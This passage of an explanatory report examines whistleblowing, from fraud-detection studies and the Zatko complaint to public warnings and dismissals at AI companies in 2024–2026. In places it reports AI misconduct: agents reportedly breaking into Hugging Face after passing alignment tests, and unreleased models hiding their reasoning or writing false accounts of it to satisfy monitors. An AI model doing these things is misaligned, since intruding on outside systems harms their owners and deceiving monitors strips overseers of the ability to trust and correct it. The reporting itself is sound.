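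The FTC was a good choice to receive the complaint, because an FTC order had required Twitter to run a proper security programme since 2011. If Zatko was right, Twitter was violating that order. But nobody outside the company could count its servers or see who had access to them, and Twitter said the complaint was full of inaccuracies. One of his broader claims, that Twitter was badly protected against its own staff, had some independent support. In August 2022 a jury convicted a former employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, though the employee had left Twitter years before Zatko arrived.

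In the two years after Zatko's complaint, neither the SEC nor the FTC announced a penalty based on it. Twitter did agree to pay a $150 million penalty in 2022, but the FTC announced it in May, two months before the complaint. That penalty concerned phone numbers and email addresses that users had given for security and Twitter had used for advertising.

Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of an agreement to buy Twitter, made the quickest use of the complaint. In September, a Delaware judge let him add Zatko's allegations to his case. Musk completed the purchase in October at the original price, so the court never decided whether the allegations were true. He also dismissed the chief executive and much of the staff, which makes it very hard to know what the complaint would otherwise have achieved.

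### Who finds corporate fraud

Four cases can't show how often employees are the ones who expose wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) tried to measure this in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, starting with lawsuits that shareholders had brought against large US companies over alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004. They removed cases that looked weak, such as those that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for under $3 million, which left 216. Almost all of these ended in a settlement without any admission of wrongdoing, so some may have been mistakes or gross negligence rather than fraud.

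For each case they read about 800 news articles to find out who had first revealed the problem. In 64 cases it was the company's own management or board. The table shows the other 152.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
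| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Others | About 5% |

Employees brought more cases to light than any other group, but still only about one in six, or one in eight if the 64 internal cases are included. The true share may be higher, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and short sellers. Dyck and colleagues also credit only whoever started the scandal. At the energy company Enron, they credit the Wall Street Journal's Texas edition, not Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower. Under the same rule, Krupski would get no credit for the Autopilot recall.

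The study's most cited finding is about rewards. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such frauds are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Three whistleblowers in the sample whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

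Dyck and colleagues checked two other possible causes of the gap. It remained after they accounted for whether an industry was heavily regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. They also found a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits in health care than elsewhere, which is some evidence against the fear that rewards attract false claims. But the percentages imply only about seven employee cases out of 17 in health care, so two or three cases either way would change the result considerably.

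The evidence for legal protection is weaker. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies more protection from dismissal, but the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% before the Act to 13% after it. The study found no sign that the protection helped, though this doesn't show that protection is useless. Auditors became much more active at the same time, which would lower everyone else's share, and the data end only two years after the Act.

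These figures may not carry over to AI safety. Ruth's loophole, unlike a fraud, may break no law and has left no false accounts to find. The figures also describe publicly traded companies, where analysts and short sellers make money by finding bad news. OpenAI has no listed shares to sell short. If outsiders have less reason to look, employees have to detect a larger share of the problems, and 17% might be far too low for such a company.

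Timing also matters more for dangerous AI models than for fraud. An employee who exposes a three-year-old fraud can still save investors from a fourth year and help them recover some of their losses, but reporting a dangerous model after a catastrophe does little to reduce the harm. The health-care result is most relevant to AI companies that sell to the government, because a company that lied about a safety test to win a public contract might be liable under the False Claims Act.

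### What the effective disclosures shared

Documents mattered in all four cases, largely because they moved the argument away from the whistleblower. Facebook could belittle Haugen's experience, but it still had to respond to the findings of its own research. An anonymous case in AIWI's collection shows that documents can have an effect even when their source is unknown. In August 2025 the press obtained a 200-page internal document in which Meta allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. According to AIWI, 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. The collection also includes anonymous reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. AIWI's summary mentions no official response to these reports, perhaps because the reported decision broke no clear rule.

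Reaching someone with legal power over the particular problem also helped. The agency Cheung wrote to could enter the laboratory and revoke its certificate. The SEC has far larger powers, but no penalty clearly resulted from the reports Haugen, Krupski and Zatko made to it.

The third condition was that outsiders could check the harm once they knew where to look. Inspectors could examine a Theranos laboratory, and reporters could call Tesla's customers. Zatko's case suggests that this matters a lot. He had documents, seniority, good lawyers and a regulator with an order to enforce, but only Twitter could confirm most of what he said, and his disclosure has achieved the least. One case is weak evidence, though, and Musk's takeover of Twitter makes this one harder to interpret.

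Press attention seems to have helped where documents alone were not enough. Comparing attempts by the same person helps show this, because the evidence stays roughly constant while the recipient changes. Shultz told New York regulators, Holmes and the Wall Street Journal much the same things, and only the Journal's involvement led to anything visible. Krupski's reports to two US regulators had no public result for eighteen months, until Handelsblatt published. However, inspectors responding to Cheung's complaint arrived before the first article appeared.

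Most outsiders could check Ruth's transcript only once the model is public, too late to prevent the launch. The four cases also give little reason to expect a fast response. Facebook paused its children's product within two weeks of the first article, but Theranos kept its laboratory certificate for more than two years after Shultz wrote to New York. An external evaluator that already had access to the unreleased model could check Ruth's claim much sooner than any of the recipients in these cases.

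Jennifer Gibson of Psst.org told GIJN that technology companies responded to Haugen by restricting access to information and watching employees more closely, and that people now come to her with smaller pieces of information. Another anonymous report in AIWI's collection, from February 2026, describes a special version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team used to compare news stories based on leaks with staff messages and work out who could have seen the information. Service engineers who can open all of a company's files, as Krupski could, are probably much rarer today.

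### The warnings that nobody records

AIWI found more than 70 cases and has published 22, chosen for their connection to AI safety or to frontier AI companies, which is reasonable for a resource meant to help insiders. It reports that all six named cases had an impact on the company. But AIWI counts increased public scrutiny as impact, and it was unlikely to have learned of a case that nobody scrutinised. It also did not ask the companies for their side.

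Collections of published cases, including Beri and Baker's thirty, leave out insiders who gave up before the press heard about them. Suppose 100 insiders report a danger, 90 give up after a manager ignores them, and the press hears about the other ten. If all ten lead to some change, the published cases will show a success rate of 100%, while the rate for everyone who tried is 10%. An insider who reads such a collection may be too hopeful about the result, and possibly too afraid of retaliation, since cases in which a manager quietly fixed the problem are missing too.

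The same bias affects conclusions about what makes a disclosure succeed. If most failed disclosures also came with good documents, documents would not explain why the famous ones worked. Testing this would require a list of failed disclosures. Regulators, company hotlines and others who keep such lists rarely publish them.

Research on fraud gives some idea of how much could be missing. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that normally only about one corporate fraud in three is detected. The estimate comes from comparing how much fraud came to light in normal times with how much came to light after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, when its former clients were examined unusually closely. The undetected frauds include ones that no employee tried to report, so the estimate is not a failure rate for whistleblowers. But employees must have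 tried to report some of them, as Shultz did at Theranos. His anonymous complaint to New York is known today only because a reporter later found him, and it would probably still be unknown if Theranos had survived.

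## Public warnings by employees of AI companies

Shultz, Haugen, Krupski and Zatko all described things that had already happened. Most of the many public warnings that employees of AI companies have issued since 2024 are about things that might happen, which makes them harder to check. Some contain new facts. Others offer the judgement of someone who knows the subject well, which can be valuable but which readers must take partly on trust. If Ruth says she got past her company's filter on the day her manager added it, an official can ask to see the test, but if she says the company is reckless, the official can only decide how much weight to give her opinion.

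### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including four current OpenAI employees. Of the seven named signatories, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company. The New York Post (2024) also counted Anthropic among the signatories' employers, apparently because Nanda had once worked there. Three leading computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

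The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let employees raise concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
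4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other procedures had failed.

The signatories put two limits on the fourth request. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company had an adequate anonymous procedure, people should try it first. A company could therefore have removed much of the case for going public by granting the second request. The letter does not specify who would decide whether a procedure was adequate.

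The letter contains almost no new facts. The signatories wrote that companies had non-public information about the limits of their systems and safeguards, but they gave no examples. Kokotajlo was more specific in interviews, where he described Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in Bing. This gave Microsoft a definite claim to respond to. The company first denied his account and later acknowledged that it had tried an early version of the model on some users in India.

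OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and had an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. The *AIWorkers Petition*, from the US campaign group UltraViolet, later complained that the employees had won no public guarantees from their companies. OpenAI did publish its whistleblowing policy that October. The current version partly grants the second request, since staff can report anonymously, but their reports go to the company's own Compliance team, not an independent organisation.

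### Testimony to the Senate

William Saunders, a signatory who had worked at OpenAI for three years, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An investigator could check this claim by examining old access records or questioning other engineers. The disclosure would not have helped thieves if OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses before he testified.

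His other claims were less new or harder to check. He told senators that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but OpenAI had said so itself when it released the model the week before. He thought someone might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of valuable work, in as little as three years. He also said OpenAI had repeatedly put speed ahead of rigour when testing for dangerous capabilities. An investigator could check that claim, but would first need to know which tests he meant.

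Helen Toner testified at the same hearing. She had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman and then had to take him back. She said insiders and the public differed most over AGI. Outsiders tended to regard it as science fiction or marketing, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were seriously trying to build it, and many of their staff thought it could be extremely disruptive or even kill everyone. She also said her time on the board had convinced her that a company's internal safeguards are fragile when a lot of money is at stake. These are judgements, though a director is unusually well placed to assess internal safeguards.

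The day before the hearing, OpenAI announced that its safety committee would become an independent committee of the board. Two years later, Congress had still not passed a law to protect AI whistleblowers.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in the New York Times. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them. Hitzig feared that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate users in ways nobody yet knew how to detect or prevent. OpenAI had promised advertisements would not affect the model's answers and advertisers would not see users' conversations. She expected the first advertisements to follow those rules, but thought the income would give the company a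 strong incentive to break them later.

Although her essay reveals no secrets, outsiders can test its prediction by comparing OpenAI's future advertising rules with the original ones. She also suggested alternatives, such as charging businesses that profit from the technology to fund free access for everyone else.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in the same week with a public letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that he was leaving partly to write poetry.

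Sharma gave no examples, so his remark about values could mean that Anthropic had broken a safety commitment or that he had experienced the ordinary compromises of any job. A broken commitment would have mattered a great deal to a regulator. Since nobody can tell which he meant, his letter is better evidence about his state of mind than about Anthropic.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest of these warnings came on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let people set the pace of automated AI development, according to Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*. The petition had 1,386 signatories when Jasmine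 Wang wrote about it.

The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. This may explain why so many senior people could agree. According to Fortune (2026), they included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Allwork.Space quotes friendly replies from OpenAI, which said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and from Anthropic, which said that its own research pointed to the need for tools to do so.

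The letter's main new fact is the number of people who signed it, which Wang estimates is almost a tenth of those working at frontier AI companies. The signatures are not a survey of employees' views, since some of those who didn't sign may have disagreed and some may never have seen the letter. Signing was also fairly safe for Anthropic employees because their chief executive had signed, so the number is weak evidence of how many would have signed a demand that he opposed.

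### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a series of posts on X, he wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

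His claims were more careful than that phrase suggests. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he criticized the companies' safety work as too weak for the pressure they were under, not as fake. In his view, many OpenAI staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed that someone less careful would win if they stopped. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he was hopeful about agreements between US companies to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

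The posts contain no accusations of specific acts. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His warning was a forecast. He worried about what a company under competitive pressure would do later, and he never claimed to have evidence of wrongdoing.

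Sceptics have long suspected that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful. Coxon could answer that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, since he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. This is a good reason to believe he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Solving alignment here means ensuring that an AI far more capable than people pursues the aims its developers intend. The percentage is a personal estimate that nobody can check in time for it to be useful. The remark about the plan is more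 informative because it describes the state of Anthropic's work, comes from someone responsible for that work, and does not obviously benefit the company.

Such statements can lose their content when others repeat them. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* reports Hubinger's estimate as a "nonzero chance", which almost anyone could agree with, including people who think he is badly mistaken.

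### How staff organised

At Anthropic, one employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said what they had all been saying, and another wrote that he "took the group chat public". The New York Times reported these messages in an article, also carried by The Irish Times, based on interviews with a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Six people said that some staff were now urging top executives to pause development. That week, Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

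Other employees began to speak under their own names. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. This fits the idea that many people will speak out only after someone else has. The Hugging Face break-in may have made all of them more willing to talk regardless of who had spoken before, but Hubinger, at least, was answering Coxon directly.

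Two days after Coxon's posts, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It had begun as an informal project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers hold their companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin asked people who were also thinking of resigning to consider how they could use their influence if they stayed.

The coalition could make warnings more informative as well as more frequent. A company's safety commitments are usually public, so employees who compare them with what the company does can report a broken promise instead of a general fear. Members would still be bound by confidentiality agreements, and a manager who found out who had joined would know whom to suspect of leaking. The coalition was days old when the New York Times described it, and there is no good evidence yet that it has changed a company's decision.

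### Why the order of events does not prove influence

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. The timing alone does not show that Coxon, a junior researcher, changed the industry's policy.

But Amodei had been moving in this direction for months. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes an essay from June in which he called for binding regulation and wrote that "the risks are clearly here". In July he signed "Pacing the Frontier". That month OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems, and both paused some evaluations. These incidents helped persuade Coxon to leave. They could also have prompted Amodei's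 later essay, which he may have been drafting before he heard of Coxon's plans.

The June essay and the July letter do not settle the question either, because neither said that companies had to slow down now. Amodei went further between late July and 12 September, and Coxon's posts appeared in that period. They could have influenced him through the staff who were pressing executives for a pause, or by guaranteeing a large audience for an essay on the subject. Coxon probably affected the essay's timing or tone more than its substance. The best evidence would be dated drafts of the essay, which Anthropic has.

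### Testimony in New York

Coxon repeated his warning to the New York City Council on 5 October. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon testified voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, appeared under subpoena. A subpoena is a legal order to give evidence, which makes it much harder for a former employer to object to the testimony.

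This time Coxon gave some details of his work, saying that towards the end of his time at Anthropic he had been trying to "automate" himself. He said AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and people no longer checked it very carefully. Anthropic had already made the first claim, with its own figures. The second is new and could be checked, for example by asking a company what share of its AI-written code a person reads before it goes into use, and how long that takes.

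Turner's testimony was the most specific. He had tried to stop Google signing an agreement with the Pentagon that, he said, contained no restrictions on killer robots or mass spying. He sent Hassabis 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, who by Turner's account had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. This is only Turner's version, and Google may have had reasons he didn't know about. But because he named the people involved and described a document, a reporter or a committee could question them and request it.

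Kokotajlo spoke mostly about the industry as a whole. He thought companies were poor at noticing when a model was misaligned and would soon get worse at it. As an example, he said OpenAI's agents had scored reasonably well on alignment tests before they broke into Hugging Face. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years earlier, so a subpoena could hardly have made him reveal much about its current models.

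### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The companies had found the models difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

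Researchers commonly monitor models by reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The sources' most concrete claim is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning completely, or write a false account of it to satisfy the people watching. Researchers had published milder examples before, including a 2025 Anthropic study in which models often left out what had really influenced their answers. The sources added that the problem had become worse in models that outsiders could not test.

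Mills doesn't name the models, describe a test or say how often this happened, so the claim that the companies can't control their unreleased models rests on the sources. The models' capability is easier to check because there is public evidence for it. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and other mathematicians can examine the proof.

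Two dozen sources are much better than one, but they may not be independent. If 20 of them attended the same presentation about a test, their agreement confirms that the presentation took place but adds no evidence about what the test showed. The number of sources also doesn't measure how common the fear is. Reporters hear more from worried employees than from contented ones, and two dozen people would be less than 0.2% of a workforce of 15,000, even if all of them worked at these companies.

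Neither company denied the report. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. The Anthropic spokesperson thus conceded much of what the sources feared, but disputed that keeping models internal would solve it.

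Politicians reacted the same day. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* quotes Representative Greg Casar as saying that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Twenty House Democrats had already asked Altman in October to protect whistleblowers, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

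Six days after the Axios report, Amodei published another essay. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he asked Congress to give the government power to halt development of dangerous models, and to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train the next ones. He also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining a new model by at least six weeks. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

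Here the order of events is even weaker evidence of influence than in September. Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned a delay to pretraining in the Axios report. If this was the same delay, the company had decided on it before the report appeared. Democrats had also won control of the next Congress, which gave the companies a good reason to say what sort of law they wanted. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, any such law would probably be hard to pass, partly because President Trump opposes measures that might hold the industry back.

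### What each warning added

| Date | Who | Channel | New facts | Company reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Open letter | Almost none | OpenAI welcomed debate, Google declined to comment | OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October |
| September 2024 | Saunders, former OpenAI researcher, and Toner, former director | Senate testimony | Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | OpenAI had announced an independent safety committee the day before | No federal law to protect AI whistleblowers by November 2026 |
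| February 2026 | Hitzig, OpenAI researcher | Newspaper essay | None, but a testable prediction | OpenAI had already promised to keep advertisements out of answers | No known change to OpenAI's plans |
| February 2026 | Sharma, head of an Anthropic research team | Public letter | None | He made no specific charge to answer | Press coverage |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 staff, including executives | Open letter | The number of signatures | OpenAI and Anthropic broadly agreed | More people signed |
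| September 2026 | Coxon, Anthropic researcher | Posts on X | None | Neither company commented at once, but Hubinger agreed | Colleagues spoke publicly and staff organised |
| October 2026 | Turner, former Google DeepMind researcher | Testimony under subpoena | How Google handled his objections to a contract | Company witnesses could not say how large the risk from AI was | The council was considering several AI bills |
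| November 2026 | More than two dozen sources | Anonymous interviews | Unreleased models hide their reasoning, but no figures | OpenAI cited new safety rules, Anthropic a delay | Both chief executives called for limits |

### Vague warnings and confidentiality

Critics complain that warnings like these alarm people without telling them anything. Platformer said this about the "Right to Warn" letter on the day it appeared. A legislator who reads that AI may kill everyone by 2030 does not know what to ask a company or what to put in a law. If the warnings continue and no disaster happens, the public may also stop listening before an employee comes forward with a precise warning.

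Confidentiality agreements are the usual explanation for why employees don't give details. This was a good explanation in June 2024, when former OpenAI staff had only just learned that the company would not take their equity for criticising it, and they still had to keep its secrets. It does not explain Coxon's posts, since he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. For the Axios sources, fear of being identified probably mattered at least as much as any contract, since few people may have seen any particular test result.

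Confidentiality also prevents less than many employees may think. Saunders described a serious security failure without explaining how to exploit it. Turner described who received a document and what they did with it, without giving competitors any information about how Google's models work. Facts about how a company made a decision are often easier to disclose safely than facts about its technology, and outsiders need less expertise to judge them. However, most confidentiality agreements cover both kinds of facts, and Turner was protected by a subpoena.

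When a warning contains only a judgement, its strength as evidence depends heavily on how many people could have issued it. Suppose each of the 15,000 people at frontier AI companies has a one in 5,000 chance each year of resigning with a public warning, because a large workforce includes a few people who are unusually anxious or brave. There would then be an average of three such resignations a year, and a 95% chance of at least one in any given year, even if the danger had not changed. A single alarmed resignation is therefore weak evidence that the danger has grown. Thirty in a year would be much stronger evidence, and so would one by somebody who had publicly defended the company's safety record until then.

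Employees' informed judgement still matters, because the people who build the models may best understand some dangers that have not happened yet and have left no document to disclose. Their opinions would be more useful if an independent body asked all of them the same questions anonymously and published the answers every few months. Officials could then see whether the typical employee was becoming more worried, instead of guessing from whoever happened to resign.

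A vague warning can also be useful to someone with the power to demand details, because they can learn from it what to ask. After reading the Axios report, a committee could ask both companies how often their newest models had written false accounts of their reasoning, who had seen the results and what those people decided. The sources could not have safely published the answers themselves.

Ruth could do something similar without publishing her transcript. She could say that her company had known of a dangerous fault eleven days before a launch, that its only fix had failed by the same evening, and that nobody had repeated the test since. None of this would help an attacker much, and an official could check all of it in an afternoon, but she would probably still be breaking her confidentiality agreement.

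## Dismissals and the dispute over retaliation

If Ruth made that statement and her company dismissed her, the company could truthfully say that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. She could also truthfully reply that nobody had cared about the agreement until she embarrassed the company. Her breach would not settle a dispute over retaliation, because the dispute is about why the company acted.

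### Why motive is hard to prove

The best test of whether a dismissal was retaliation is how the company would have treated someone who broke the same rule but had never raised a concern. Only the company has the records that could show this, such as the investigation's report, managers' messages and files on earlier offenders. It has good reasons to withhold them, because they contain private information about other employees and publicly accusing the dismissed employee could lead to a defamation suit. Privacy is a weaker reason for not telling the employee herself what she is accused of, but a lawyer may still advise silence because a written reason can become evidence in court.

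When a company dismisses only safety critics, the coincidence can look more suspicious than it is. Suppose that 30 people at Ruth's company have used an unapproved messaging app for work, that three of them have criticised the company's safety record, and that the company dismisses only those three for using the app. If it had chosen three of the 30 at random, the chance of picking all three critics would be 1 in 4,060. But suppose the company was looking for a leak to an outside researcher, and only four of the 30 knew him, including all three critics. If it chose three of those four at random, the chance would be 1 in 4. People who worry about safety talk more to outside safety groups, so they have more opportunities to break rules about information, and both honest and dishonest leak investigations will often start with them.

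### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru jointly led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. She and colleagues had written a paper with outside academics about the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and wrote that she would work out a date to leave if the company could not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation.

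Gebru says that she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had sent the paper for review a day before its deadline instead of two weeks, that it ignored relevant research, and that Gebru had decided to leave.

Much of the correspondence is public. Platformer published Dean's message and an email in which Gebru had complained to colleagues about the review and about Google's diversity efforts. Gebru posted part of the company's reply to her conditions, in which a manager wrote that her employment should end sooner than she had proposed because parts of her email to colleagues were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Her criticism, or at least the way she expressed it, therefore helped determine when she left, but it is less clear that it caused her departure, since she had raised the possibility of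 leaving herself.

Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature reviews. If that was typical, Google held Gebru to a stricter standard, which can be evidence of motive, but one researcher's experience doesn't show that it was typical. Google's chief executive promised a review of her departure, and the company finished it in February 2021 without publishing the findings.

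That month Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, and said she had moved confidential documents out of the company. Press reports said she had been using a program to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. If both accounts are right, she broke company rules by collecting that evidence.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company had accused them of leaking information, but that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

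Aschenbrenner gave his account that June, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with board members. The company gave him a formal warning for this. When it later dismissed him, he said, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. The alleged leak was a planning document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for sensitive material. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

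OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. The newspaper had learned that a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. The breach suggests that Aschenbrenner's fear of theft was reasonable, but it doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed him. The main documents in the case, the memo and the planning document, are not public, so readers can't check either side's version against them.

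Office politics may have been a third motive for Aschenbrenner's dismissal. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he appears not to have signed the November 2023 letter in which 95% of staff demanded Sam Altman's return. Silicon describes him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had reportedly played a key role in removing Altman. This could explain the dismissal better than the memo or the leak, though nobody has produced direct evidence for it.

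### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a case that resembles Aschenbrenner's. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had led the writing of a 2025 paper urging developers to preserve people's ability to monitor models' written reasoning. Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, co-wrote it. By summer 2026 they were worried about new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less.

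A Wall Street Journal article, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what happened next. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

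Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed to let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak became METR's main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the records, so he was helping to investigate an OpenAI incident while campaigning against a type of model design. Korbak wrote to him on the company's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak's job included messaging him about the records, but outsiders cannot tell whether the two discussed anything else.

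On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff questioned several employees and asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source, and the three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

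The table lists the reasons each of the three says they heard, drawn from their posts and interviews. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) also includes Wang's explanation of how she came to have access to the executive's email.

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's comment on the point |
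|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and using unsanctioned channels with a third party | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same comment on Signal |
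| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |

OpenAI's public explanation has been that all three mishandled sensitive information. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that each had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct but did not describe any specific act. These statements are vague but don't contradict one another. The comment on Wang's email access comes closest to a contradiction, if her account of the stated reason is right, but OpenAI may have objected to how she used that access.

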